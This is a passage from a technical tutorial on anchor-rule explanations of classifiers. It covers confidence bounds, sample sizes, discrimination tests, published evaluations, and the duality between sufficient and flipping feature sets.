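| {cast} | 6 | – | 0.90 |

The strongest rival to {great} is {not}, whose upper bound is 0.24 above the lower bound of {great}, so the program takes more samples for both. If the next ten samples for {great} all agree, its lower bound rises to 0.86. The comparison then ends once no rival has an upper bound above 0.96. The bounds for {bad} and {cast} are already low enough, so neither needs another query.

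When the beam holds several rules, the program has to separate the rules it keeps from those it drops. Seldon's open-source library Alibi, which includes the method, samples the kept rule with the lowest lower bound and the dropped rule with the highest upper bound. These are the two rules most likely to be in the wrong group.

### How many samples a rule needs to pass

The best candidate rule becomes an anchor only if the lower bound on its precision is above $\tau$. The program keeps sampling until that happens or until the upper bound is below $\tau$, in which case the rule fails.

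If 97 of 100 samples agree, the estimated precision is 0.97, but the lower bound is only about 0.91. The true precision could be well below the required 0.95, so the algorithm keeps sampling. If 970 of 1,000 agree, the lower bound is about 0.955 and the algorithm accepts the rule.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on how far the rule's precision is above the threshold. The next table gives the approximate number needed to pass at $\tau = 0.95$ with our simplified term. Its last column uses a Hoeffding bound, as the method's 2016 forerunner did. The margin of error in that bound is the same whatever the observed rate.

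| Samples that agree | Samples needed, KL bound | Samples needed, Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2,660 | 15,000 |
| 97% | 610 | 3,700 |
| 99% | 120 | 940 |
| 100% | 59 | 600 |

The last row for the KL bound is easy to check. A rule with a true precision of 0.95 would produce 59 consecutive agreements with probability $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$, just under the accepted risk of 0.05.

The KL bound needs fewer samples because rates near 0 or 1 vary little from sample to sample. Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos (2017), in *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, used this fact to find the funniest of about 5,000 captions in a weekly *New Yorker* cartoon contest, where many captions had average ratings close to 0. It also helps in anchor searches, where the rules that matter have precisions close to 1.

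Deciding whether a rule meets the 0.95 precision threshold could take an enormous number of samples if its precision is almost exactly 0.95. KL-LUCB can also need very many samples to separate two candidate rules, in which case Ribeiro and colleagues suggest increasing $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$, or limiting the number of samples. Their explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes each.

Software may apply a looser test than the definition. Seldon's *anchor base*, a reference page for Alibi, lists a default margin of 0.05 around the required precision. With this margin, the library can accept a rule with an estimate above 0.95 and a lower bound just above 0.90, so 97 agreements in 100 samples would be enough under our simplified bound. The default beam width is 1, which reduces the beam search to the simple search that keeps one rule. For tabular data, Seldon's *anchor tabular distributed*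 gives defaults of 0.1 for $\delta$ and 0.15 for the tolerance. An investigator who reports an anchor rule should therefore include these settings.

### What the program selects on classifiers we understand

To check the anchor method, Lopardo and colleagues analyzed mathematically how it behaves on text classifiers whose workings are already known. They studied an exhaustive version of the search, which considers every subset of the words, keeps those with a precision of at least 0.95, and returns the shortest, choosing the most precise if several are equally short.

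Their analysis follows the default settings of the original software, which replaces each word outside the rule with the token "UNK" with probability one half. The 2018 paper instead describes replacing words with similar ones. The analysis also assumes that the classifier ignores word order and represents a text by TF-IDF, which counts each word and gives more weight to words that occur in few documents.

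The exhaustive search never selects a word that the classifier ignores, provided each rule's precision is computed exactly. The actual software can select such words because it estimates precision from random samples. In the running example, {great, cast} has the same precision as {great}, so only the preference for short rules keeps "cast" out.

An anchor rule can omit a word that an if-then classifier requires if the input repeats that word often enough. Suppose a classifier returns "positive" exactly when a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the search correctly returns {very, good}. But if the review contains "very" five times and "good" once, it returns {good} alone. The program replaces each occurrence separately, so all five copies of "very" disappear with probability $2^{-5} \approx 3\%$. The rule {good} therefore has a precision of 97% and passes. With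 four copies, the probability is 6%, the precision is 94%, and the rule fails.

Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this by running the actual software 100 times on each version of the review. The rule usually included "very" when the word appeared four times in the review, and usually omitted it when the word appeared five times. A reader who sees the rule {good} will expect a positive label for any review containing "good", but the classifier labels those without "very" negative. The rule is precise for altered copies of one repetitive review but wrong about many other reviews. LIME avoids this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

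For linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, the frequency of a word across documents matters instead. Let $\lambda_j$ be the classifier's weight for word $j$, and let

$$v_j = \ln\frac{N + 1}{N_j + 1} + 1,$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $N_j$ the number that contain the word. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and using an approximation to precision that improves for texts with many distinct words, the search selects only words that favour the predicted class. It adds them in order of $\lambda_j v_j$, from the highest down, until the rule is precise enough.

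Suppose a collection has 999 reviews, of which 199 contain "great" and 9 contain "superb". Then $v_j$ is about 2.6 for "great" and 5.6 for "superb". Even if the classifier's weight for "great" is twice its weight for "superb", "superb" comes first, since $1 \times 5.6$ exceeds $2 \times 2.6$. This is the right order because the classifier also multiplies each weight by $v_j$.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained logistic classifiers on three collections of reviews and compared the words in each rule with the same number of top-ranked words. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, where 1 means identical sets. The average overlap across all positive reviews was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. For reviews the classifier gave a positive probability below 0.75, the average rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59, respectively.

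They attribute the difference to how many rules are precise enough to pass. If a review is full of praise, many short rules pass, and the software returns one of them more or less at random. That rule is still correct, but the choice of these words over others carries no information. For a less certain prediction, few short rules pass, so the choice reflects the classifier's weights.

The researchers then tried neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. They replaced the fixed weight $\lambda_j$ with the gradient of the network's output with respect to each word's value. The similarity was between 0.45 and 0.76 over all positive reviews, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for those with a probability below 0.75. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that the same method would predict anchor rules for any classifier with gradients. This conjecture goes well beyond the evidence, because all the networks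 received word counts without word order, whereas modern language models use word order. The method also requires gradients, so an investigator with only black-box access still has to run the search.

### Reusing rules from earlier inputs

The search takes a long time when each query is slow. *ReasonX* (2026) instead trains a decision tree to imitate the model and reads the rules from the tree, and reports that this was roughly 10 to 100 times faster than an anchor search. However, the rules describe the tree, which may differ from the model.

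Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, keep querying the model but reuse work from earlier explanations. When their program explains an input, it stores an unfinished rule, from the point in the search where precision has reached 0.8. For a new input, it looks in this memory for a similar one. If it finds none, it runs the ordinary search. If it finds one, it adapts the stored rule in two steps:

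1. It replaces each feature in the rule by the most similar feature of the new input. For example, the rule {best} from "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" could become {nice} for "He was really nice today and helped me a lot".
2. It adds conditions, as in the ordinary search, until the precision reaches 0.95.

The second step tests the adapted rule on perturbed copies of the new input, so a poor match adds conditions to the rule but doesn't result in accepting an imprecise one. The table gives the average time per explanation.

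| Task and model | Ordinary search | With memory | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× | 46% |
| Sentiment, random forest | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69× | 32% |
| Sentiment, Llama 3 8B | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74× | 87% |
| Images, YOLOv8 | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92× | 47% |

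The speed-up is largest for Llama 3 8B, where the memory cut the time to explain one short film review from more than eight minutes to about one. For Gemma 2 2B, Yu and colleagues report speed-ups of 4.56 times on sentiment and 2.91 times on news topics.

The rules got slightly worse. For Llama, their average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 words and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma on sentiment, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13, a loss of almost a quarter, which Yu and colleagues call modest. The speed-ups are averages over long runs, 2,100 reviews in the case of Llama. Explaining a single prediction is no faster, because the memory starts empty.

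Yu and colleagues set $\delta = 0.6$ and describe this as the method's default, although the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under the definition above, this value requires only 40% confidence that a rule is precise enough. In our simplified bound, ten agreements in a row would be enough, instead of the 59 needed at $\delta = 0.05$. With a smaller $\delta$, both searches would need more samples, and the speed-up could be different.

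### Long rules near the decision boundary

Some predictions have no short anchor rule. The rule for the blue-collar worker, for example, needed nine conditions, and the model gave its prediction for him a probability of only 0.57. A small model shows how rule length depends on the distance to the decision boundary.

Suppose a text has 12 words of praise and a classifier returns "positive" if at least $t$ of them remain. With $t = 3$, the text is far from the boundary because it can lose nine of these words and keep its label, whereas losing any of them changes the label when $t = 12$. The table gives the shortest rule with a precision of at least 0.95 when the program keeps each free word with probability one half.

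| Words needed for "positive" | Words the text can lose | Words in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.981 | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.965 | 6.3% |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0.02% |

Near the decision boundary, the program has to fix almost every word, because random masking removes half the free words and losing more than a few would change the prediction. The resulting rule is correct but applies to hardly any other input. The reader mainly learns from it that the model was close to making a different prediction.

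A stricter threshold has a similar effect. In the second row, raising $\tau$ from 0.95 to 0.99 requires a fifth word and halves the coverage. *ReasonX* reports that real anchor rules, averaged over 100 inputs, also became longer and lost coverage as the required precision rose.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that predictions of very rare classes can also need long rules, since most random changes to the input switch the prediction to a common class. In tabular data, even a rule that uses every column may fail. Its conditions often fix ranges, such as an age between 28 and 37, and two people in the same ranges can get different labels.

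The opposite problem appears in the first row of the table, where the empty rule, which has no conditions, passes. This happens whenever the model returns the original label for nearly all perturbed inputs. If a fraud detector labels 97% of them "no fraud", the empty rule has a precision of 0.97 and the greatest possible coverage, so by the definition it is the best anchor rule. Adding an irrelevant condition, such as the day of the week, would leave the precision at about 0.97, and a reader who saw only that rule could easily think the day affected the label.

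## How to test whether a rule separates the classes

A rule can have high precision and still be uninformative about the model. For the fraud detector that labels 97% of payments "no fraud", "the payment was made on a Tuesday" is a precise rule, but payments on other days get the same label just as often. To see whether the day matters, we have to compare the model's labels when the rule holds with its labels when the rule fails.

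### Discrimination

The *discrimination* of a rule $A$ is the difference between how often the original label occurs when the rule holds and how often it occurs when the rule fails:

$$\text{disc}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\bigr) - P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 0\bigr).$$

The first term is the rule's precision. For the Tuesday rule, both terms are about 0.97, so its discrimination is about 0. The second term is undefined for the empty rule because every input satisfies it.

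The table gives the discrimination of several rules for the running example, "great cast, not bad", when $D$ keeps each word with probability one half.

| Rule | Positive when the rule holds | Positive when it fails | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| {great} | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| {not, bad} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {great, cast} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {not} | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| {cast} | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |

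The rule {not, bad} has a discrimination score below 1 because the model can still label a text that fails the rule positive if it contains "great". A moderate score may therefore mean only that other features can lead to the same label.

The rule {great, cast} also scores 0.5, although the toy classifier ignores "cast". To find such unnecessary conditions, we can compare texts that satisfy the whole rule with texts that satisfy all but one of its conditions. Texts with "great" but without "cast" are still always positive, so "cast" adds nothing. Texts with "bad" but without "not" are positive only half the time, so "not" contributes to {not, bad}.

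An anchor search already produces the numbers for a first estimate of discrimination. Let $b$ be the share of all perturbed inputs that get the original label, which is also the precision of the empty rule. Since $b$ is an average of the rates on the two sides, weighted by coverage,

$$\text{disc}(A) = \frac{\text{prec}(A) - b}{1 - \text{cov}(A)}.$$

For {great}, this gives $(1 - 0.625)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.75$, as in the table.

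The formula also shows that rules for a very common label can rarely score well. With $b = 0.97$, a rule that covers 10% of inputs has a discrimination of at most $0.03/0.9 \approx 0.033$, even with perfect precision. Such a rule may still be useful. Suppose the detector flags 0.1% of payments under £20 as fraud and 3.5% of larger ones. The discrimination of "under £20" for the label "no fraud" is only 0.034, but the detector flags larger payments 35 times as often. An investigator should therefore report both rates along with their difference.

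Ribeiro and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using balanced versions of their tabular datasets, but it can be common on other data. Alibi's documentation warns that very imbalanced datasets can typically produce an empty rule with a coverage of 1. In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) ran the anchor search on a dataset about employees leaving their jobs and got rules averaging 0.82 conditions. A rule that isn't empty has at least one condition, so at least 18% of these rules were empty.

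### Testing a rule on new inputs

An investigator can test a rule as follows:

1. Fix the rule, the label and the perturbation distribution before drawing any new inputs.
2. Draw new perturbed inputs on both sides of the rule. For the side where it holds, keep the rule's features fixed. For the other side, draw from $D$ and discard every input that satisfies the rule.
3. Repeat the comparison on real inputs, including some to which the model gives a different label.
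4. Calculate the rate on each side and a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Widen the interval if the test covers more than one rule.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size for step 2. To estimate a rate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \alpha$, it's enough to draw

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

inputs. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, that is $\ln 40 / 0.005 \approx 738$ on each side. The difference between the two rates is less certain than either rate alone, and the same inequality puts it within about 0.07.

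Suppose the toy classifier returns "positive" for all 738 copies that contain "great" and for 190 of the 738 that don't. The estimated discrimination is 0.74, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.81. For {cast}, counts of 461 and 470 would give an estimate of −0.01 and an interval from −0.08 to 0.06, which is consistent with no effect. The same sample would be too small for the payments under £20, because detecting a difference of 0.034 takes about 3,200 inputs per side with this bound. The KL bound from the anchor search takes fewer when both rates are close to 1.

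Step 3 matters because perturbed copies of one input may lack anything that could produce another label. The toy classifier labels "bad cast" and every masked copy of it negative. The empty rule therefore has a precision of 1, and a reader might conclude that the classifier labels everything negative. A single real review containing "great" refutes this. Real reviews would also show that the rule {good}, from the review that repeated "very" five times, is misleading.

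If few real inputs satisfy the rule, the investigator can insert its words into texts with the other label and see how often the label changes. The insertions can produce odd sentences, so this test only supplements the comparison of unaltered texts.

Collecting equal numbers of inputs with each label makes it easier to find exceptions but distorts the estimate of the rule's precision. Suppose a rule holds for 30% of the inputs that a model labels positive and 5% of those it labels negative. In a collection with equal numbers of each, 86% of the inputs that satisfy the rule are positive. If the model labels only 10% of ordinary inputs positive, then 40% of the ordinary inputs that satisfy the rule are positive. The investigator has to weight the two groups by how common they are among ordinary inputs before calculating precision or discrimination.

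For step 5, a simple correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of rules tested. With 20 rules, a margin of 0.05 for each rate requires 1,337 inputs per side, and with 1,000 rules it requires 2,120. The investigator has to count every rule tested on the new inputs, including those that failed and went unreported, but can leave out rules that the search rejected earlier using other samples.

### Why the search's own samples aren't a test

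A search picks rules that did well on its samples, and some of them did well by luck. Suppose it compares 100 rules that all have a true precision of 0.90, using 50 independent samples for each. Any one rule has about a 3.4% chance of agreeing with the original label on at least 49 samples, which gives it an apparent precision of 0.98 or more. The chance that at least one of the 100 rules does so is 97%. If that rule is tested again on new samples, its estimated precision will fall back to about 0.90.

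The confidence bounds in the anchor algorithm allow for this, but looser settings weaken the protection. The bounds apply only to inputs drawn from $D$ that satisfy the rule, so they don't estimate what happens on inputs that don't satisfy it or on real data.

Yao, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions*, measured the effect of this kind of selection on six real datasets. They generated 1,000 random rules with up to five conditions, each covering at least 2% of the rows, and picked the rule that agreed best with a model's labels. The chosen rules' agreement was on average 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points lower on unseen rows, depending on the dataset. These drops are modest, partly because even 2% of a dataset with 30,000 rows is 600 rows, but they could still move a rule from just above a threshold of 0.95 to just below it. Agreement can fall much further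 when rules are chosen from smaller samples, as in the example with 100 rules.

### Anchor rules on unseen data

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their rules on rows that neither the models nor the rule search had used. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each of three datasets, which covered income, reoffending after release from prison, and loans. They then generated a rule for every row of a validation set and applied it to a separate test set.

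Two simulated users applied LIME's weights, for comparison with the anchor rules. The first, a "naive" user, applied them to every test row. The second applied them only when they gave a high enough probability, with the cutoff chosen to match the precision of the anchor rules. The table gives percentages.

| Data and model | Precision, rules | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, rules | Coverage, LIME with cutoff |
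|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Reoffending, logistic | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Reoffending, trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Reoffending, network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
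| Loans, network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The rules' precision was at least 95% in seven of the nine cases and slightly lower in the other two. Their coverage was much weaker. For example, a typical rule for the neural network trained on reoffending data applied to about one row in a hundred. LIME with a cutoff covered more rows in five cases, but Ribeiro and colleagues set its cutoff using the test data, which an ordinary user couldn't do.

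This experiment measures only what happens when a rule holds. If each model gave each label to half of the test rows, the average discrimination would be roughly 0.44 to 0.70 by the formula above. That would be far better than the Tuesday rule, but confirming it would require measuring what happens when a rule doesn't hold.

The experiment with 26 students has a similar gap, because the students could answer "I don't know" when a rule didn't apply. For the remaining tests, the next table gives the approximate numbers of right and wrong answers per hundred inputs, calculated as before.

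| Test | Right, LIME | Wrong, LIME | Right, rules | Wrong, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, one explanation | 54 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| Reoffending, two explanations | 46 | 17 | 43 | 2 |
| Income, two explanations | 71 | 8 | 54 | 8 |
| First image | 41 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Second image | 41 | 13 | 27 | 0 |

LIME did better in two of these tests. After one explanation of the reoffending model, students shown LIME's weights gave more than twice as many right answers as students shown rules, and about as few wrong ones. After two explanations of the income model, they again gave more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Rules did better after a second explanation of the reoffending model, when students shown weights made many more mistakes.

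Students also answered faster with rules in every test. For example, they took an average of 10.5 seconds per prediction after seeing two rules for the income model, compared with 37.8 seconds after seeing two sets of weights. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred rules.

### When readers have to answer every question

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict a model's output for every input, including those that a rule didn't cover, to test whether an explanation also helps with those inputs. They analysed 2,166 answers from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews, and the other predicted income from tabular data.

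In the first of two tests, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the second test, students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with it.

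Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs for each class. Otherwise, a participant could score well by answering the underlying question correctly, without knowing anything about the model. In their second test, half the edits changed the model's output, so always predicting "no change" would score 50%.

The study compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME weights and anchor rules. The "decision boundary" explanation showed a contrastive example and the edits leading up to it. The "prototype" explanation showed a similar training example, and came from a separate network that classifies inputs by such similarities. The composite combined the other four. The table shows the change in students' accuracy after they saw the explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval.

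| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor rule | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

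The first two columns group the answers by data, and the last two group the same answers by test. Only LIME on the income table (p = 0.014) and prototypes on edited inputs (p = 0.032) produced a statistically significant gain. Both results are weak evidence, because we would expect about one of the 20 comparisons to look significant by chance. Neither p-value is below 0.0025, the usual 5% threshold divided by 20, although that correction is strict when the comparisons share data.

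On the income table, the interval for anchor rules runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 13.6. This rules out a very large benefit but is compatible with a useful benefit or none, so the results don't show that anchor rules are useless.

One film-review example shows why a precise rule may not help people predict a model's output. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor rule was the single word "bittersweet". Students had to predict the label after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so students could not use it to predict the new label, which was "negative". Across all the explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

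LIME's formula for the same sentence had a constant term of 0.91, and none of its five word weights exceeded 0.04 in size. According to this approximation, the model would usually favour "positive" even without "bittersweet". The rule may therefore have done little to separate the classes. The students could have seen this if the explanation had included the rate of positive labels when the word was missing. Hase and Bansal similarly conclude that better explanations will have to distinguish sufficient from necessary factors.

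Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A preference for rules, such as the one in the earlier poll, is therefore weak evidence that they help people predict a model's output.

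### Several rules for the same input

The anchor search samples at random, so repeated runs on the same input can return different rules. Amoukou and Brunel measured this on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and got an average of about 7 different rules per input. They also made 50 copies of each input with small amounts of noise that left the model's prediction unchanged. With these copies, the average was 10 rules on COMPAS, 7 on a health dataset and 14 on the data about employees.

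Amoukou and Brunel were proposing a rival method. In the test with noise, it returned 1.1 to 1.5 different rules per input. Their method fits a random forest to real data and uses it to estimate how often the prediction stays the same, so it doesn't need a new random sample for each explanation. On unseen rows, its rules were slightly more accurate than anchor rules on two datasets and equally accurate on the third, and they covered more rows on all three.

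Seven different rules may all be valid, because many short rules may pass the precision threshold, as with the reviews full of praise. But a reader who sees only one of them may think its conditions matter more than those in the other rules.

An investigator can run the search several times, collect the different rules and test them all on the same new inputs. For seven rules, estimating each rate with a margin of error of 0.05 takes 1,127 inputs per side. The test shows which rules have high discrimination and which contain idle conditions. If several rules do equally well, the explanation should list them all.

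Rules from different inputs can also conflict when an input satisfies both a rule for "positive" and a rule for "negative". Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because both rules have high precision. A calculation supports this view if both precisions are measured on the same collection of inputs. Suppose each rule covers 20% of the collection with a precision of 0.95. The exceptions to each rule then make up 1% of the collection. Every input that satisfies both rules is an exception to one of them, so the overlap can be at most 2% of the collection.

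In practice, each rule's precision is measured on perturbed copies of a different input, so the limit no longer applies. In an extreme case with the toy classifier, the search starts from "bad cast" and returns the empty rule for "negative". This rule conflicts with {great} on every text containing "great", even though both rules have a precision of 1 on their own perturbed inputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user to a conflict, investigating it and perhaps raising the precision threshold. Amoukou and Brunel use the rule with the highest precision. Querying the model on new inputs that satisfy both rules is more direct. The toy classifier labels all such inputs positive, so the investigator should keep {great} and restrict the rule for "negative".

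### Choosing a few rules to describe a whole model

A reader who wants to understand a whole model can't study a rule for every input. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose a small set of rules that together cover as many validation rows as possible. Their program starts with the rule that covers the most rows, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most rows not yet covered. Suppose one rule covers 30 rows, a second covers 28, including 25 of the same rows, and a third covers 15 rows that neither of the others covers. The program picks the first rule and then the third, because the third adds 15 new rows and the second would add only 3.

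For the boosted trees on reoffending data, a single rule covered 4.8% of the test rows on average, while ten chosen rules together covered about 50%. The model's behaviour on the other half of the rows remained unexplained.

Choosing rules by coverage alone fails when one label is very common. An empty rule for "no fraud" covers every row, so adding a rule about fraud would not increase coverage. An investigator can prevent this by choosing rules for each label separately and excluding those whose discrimination is close to zero.

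Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by using the model's scores instead of its labels. They point out that rules based on labels can change when someone moves the decision threshold, even if the model stays the same. Such rules also treat a patient with a predicted diabetes risk of 51% the same as one with a risk of 99%.

Yao and colleagues' measure, the *average black-box ranking*, orders all the inputs from the lowest score to the highest, averages the positions of those that satisfy a rule, and divides by the total number of inputs. In one of their examples, a rule covers the inputs ranked 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20 out of 20. Their average position is 16.6, so the rule gets 0.83. The highest possible value for a rule that covers five of the 20 inputs is 0.9. Yao and colleagues prove that the measure equals the rule's precision averaged over every possible threshold. A rule that covers everyone,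 such as "age is at least 0", gets about 0.5 however common either label is.

They use this measure to build lists of up to five rules, of which an input has to satisfy only one. They also build checklists, which require a minimum number of conditions, such as three out of four risk factors for diabetes. Their program starts with promising rules or conditions and improves the set by random swaps. On unseen data from the six datasets, the best lists covering 10% or 20% of the inputs achieved an average of 92.6% of the possible improvement over a random selection, and checklists achieved 92.3%.

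For comparison, they built lists from rules that matched the model's labels perfectly at a threshold of 0.5. On income data, these lists had an average ranking of 0.70, compared with 0.94 for their method. On the other five datasets, the gap was only 0.02 to 0.05. The comparison favours their method because it searches for rules with a high average ranking.

In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) aim to explain a model's confidence as well as its predicted class, using logic-based explanations. An investigator who receives only labels can't rank inputs by confidence but can still measure how well a rule separates the classes.

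## How the three explanations are related and what they can guarantee

Part of an input can be "sufficient" for a prediction in three senses, depending on what replaces the other features. Bassan, Eliav and Gur sort methods by this choice.

| A set is sufficient | What replaces the other features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| under masking | one fixed neutral value | the sufficient input subsets of Carter and colleagues |
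| with high probability | random values drawn from $D$ | anchor rules |
| with certainty | every allowed value in turn | abductive explanations |

Certainty is the standard in formal work, which analyses models with logic and mathematical proof. A set $S$ meets it if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every allowed input } z,$$

where $f$ returns a label and $(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})$ takes the features in $S$ from the original input $x$ and all others from $z$. Researchers call a minimal set of this kind an *abductive explanation*, a *prime implicant* or a *sufficient reason*.

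A small change to the toy classifier shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose it labels a text positive if the text contains "great" but not "supposedly", or contains both "not" and "bad". In "great cast, not bad", the set {great} is sufficient under masking, because the classifier labels "great" alone positive.

It is also sufficient with high probability under many distributions. Let $D$ keep each of the other three words with probability one half and otherwise replace it with a random word, which is "supposedly" 2% of the time and never "not" or "bad". "Supposedly" then appears in $1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3.0\%$ of the copies. In 0.25% of all copies, "supposedly" appears but "not" and "bad" both remain and keep the label positive. The rule {great} therefore has a precision of about 97%, above the usual threshold of 95%.

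But {great} is not sufficient with certainty, because "great cast, supposedly funny" is negative. The set {not, bad} is sufficient with certainty, because no word in the other two places can change the prediction.

Amoukou and Brunel add a condition between high probability and certainty. An anchor rule's precision is an average over the inputs that satisfy the rule. They instead require the prediction to be stable for every combination of values that the rule allows. Suppose a rule covers ten ages equally, and the label holds for everyone at nine of these ages but for only 60% of people at the tenth. The average is 96%, so the rule passes as an anchor, but it fails their test because of the tenth age.

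### How sufficient sets determine flipping sets

A set of features is a *flipping set* if some allowed change to one or more of them, with all other features fixed, changes the label. If distance is the number of changed features, the smallest flipping set gives the nearest contrastive example.

In *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimal sufficient sets determine the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa, if "sufficient" means that a set guarantees the prediction. Each minimal flipping set is a *minimal hitting set* of the minimal sufficient sets, meaning that it shares at least one feature with every sufficient set and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. Their proof builds on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems.

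A sufficient set $S$ and a flipping set $F$ must share a feature. If they didn't, changing $F$ could flip the label while $S$ stayed fixed, so $S$ wouldn't guarantee the label.

Conversely, suppose a set $H$ shares a feature with every flipping set. The features outside $H$ share nothing with $H$, so they can't form a flipping set. No change to them flips the label, so $H$ is sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets, meaning the sets that share a feature with every flipping set, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

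The same argument works with the roles exchanged. If $H$ shares a feature with every sufficient set, the features outside $H$ can't be sufficient, so some change to the features in $H$ flips the label.

We can check this on the original toy classifier, where each word can only be kept or masked. The minimal sufficient sets of "great cast, not bad" are {great} and {not, bad}. A set that hits both needs "great" and one of the other two words, so the minimal flipping sets are {great, not} and {great, bad}, the two deletions that turned the text negative earlier. The minimal sets that hit both of these are {great} and {not, bad}, the original sufficient sets. The word "cast" appears in none of these sets. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general rule that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set.

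The duality can also expose a missing explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small decision tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips a text. The tree returns "skips" for long texts and "reads" for short texts in a new thread. For short follow-ups, it returns "reads" only if the user knows the author. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient set. It omits {short, known author}, which is also sufficient because the tree returns "reads" for a short text by a known author in either kind of thread. The duality exposes the omission because, if {short, new thread} were the only minimal sufficient set, changing the thread alone would flip the prediction, and it doesn't. Given both sufficient sets, the minimal flipping sets are {length} and {thread, author}.

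A program can use the duality to find the smallest sufficient set without testing every smaller one. It collects flipping sets, finds the smallest set that hits all of them, and checks whether that set is sufficient. If not, the failed check yields another flipping set. In the running example, if the program has collected only {great, not}, it might try {not} first. Masking "great" and "bad" flips the label, so the program adds {great, bad} to its collection. The smallest set that hits both is {great}, which passes the check. No smaller set can be sufficient, because it would miss at least one of the collected flipping sets.

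*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that this approach is often more efficient than computing a smallest sufficient set directly. Finding a smallest hitting set is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers can often do it.

### Searches that allow different changes

The proof assumes that both kinds of set allow the same changes. If they don't, a sufficient set and a contrastive set may share no word, even when both are correct. With the altered classifier, {great} is sufficient under masking, but a contrastive search that can insert any word will find "great cast, supposedly bad", which is negative and changes only "not", so the contrastive set is {not}.

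Using the same mask in both searches doesn't guarantee that sufficient sets and flipping sets overlap if sufficiency is tested with only one query. The classifier that counts negations labels both "never not good" and "good" positive, so {good} is sufficient under masking. Masking only "never" leaves "not good", which is negative, so {never} is a flipping set that doesn't overlap with {good}. The sufficiency test missed this because its single query masked both negations and didn't test "not good".

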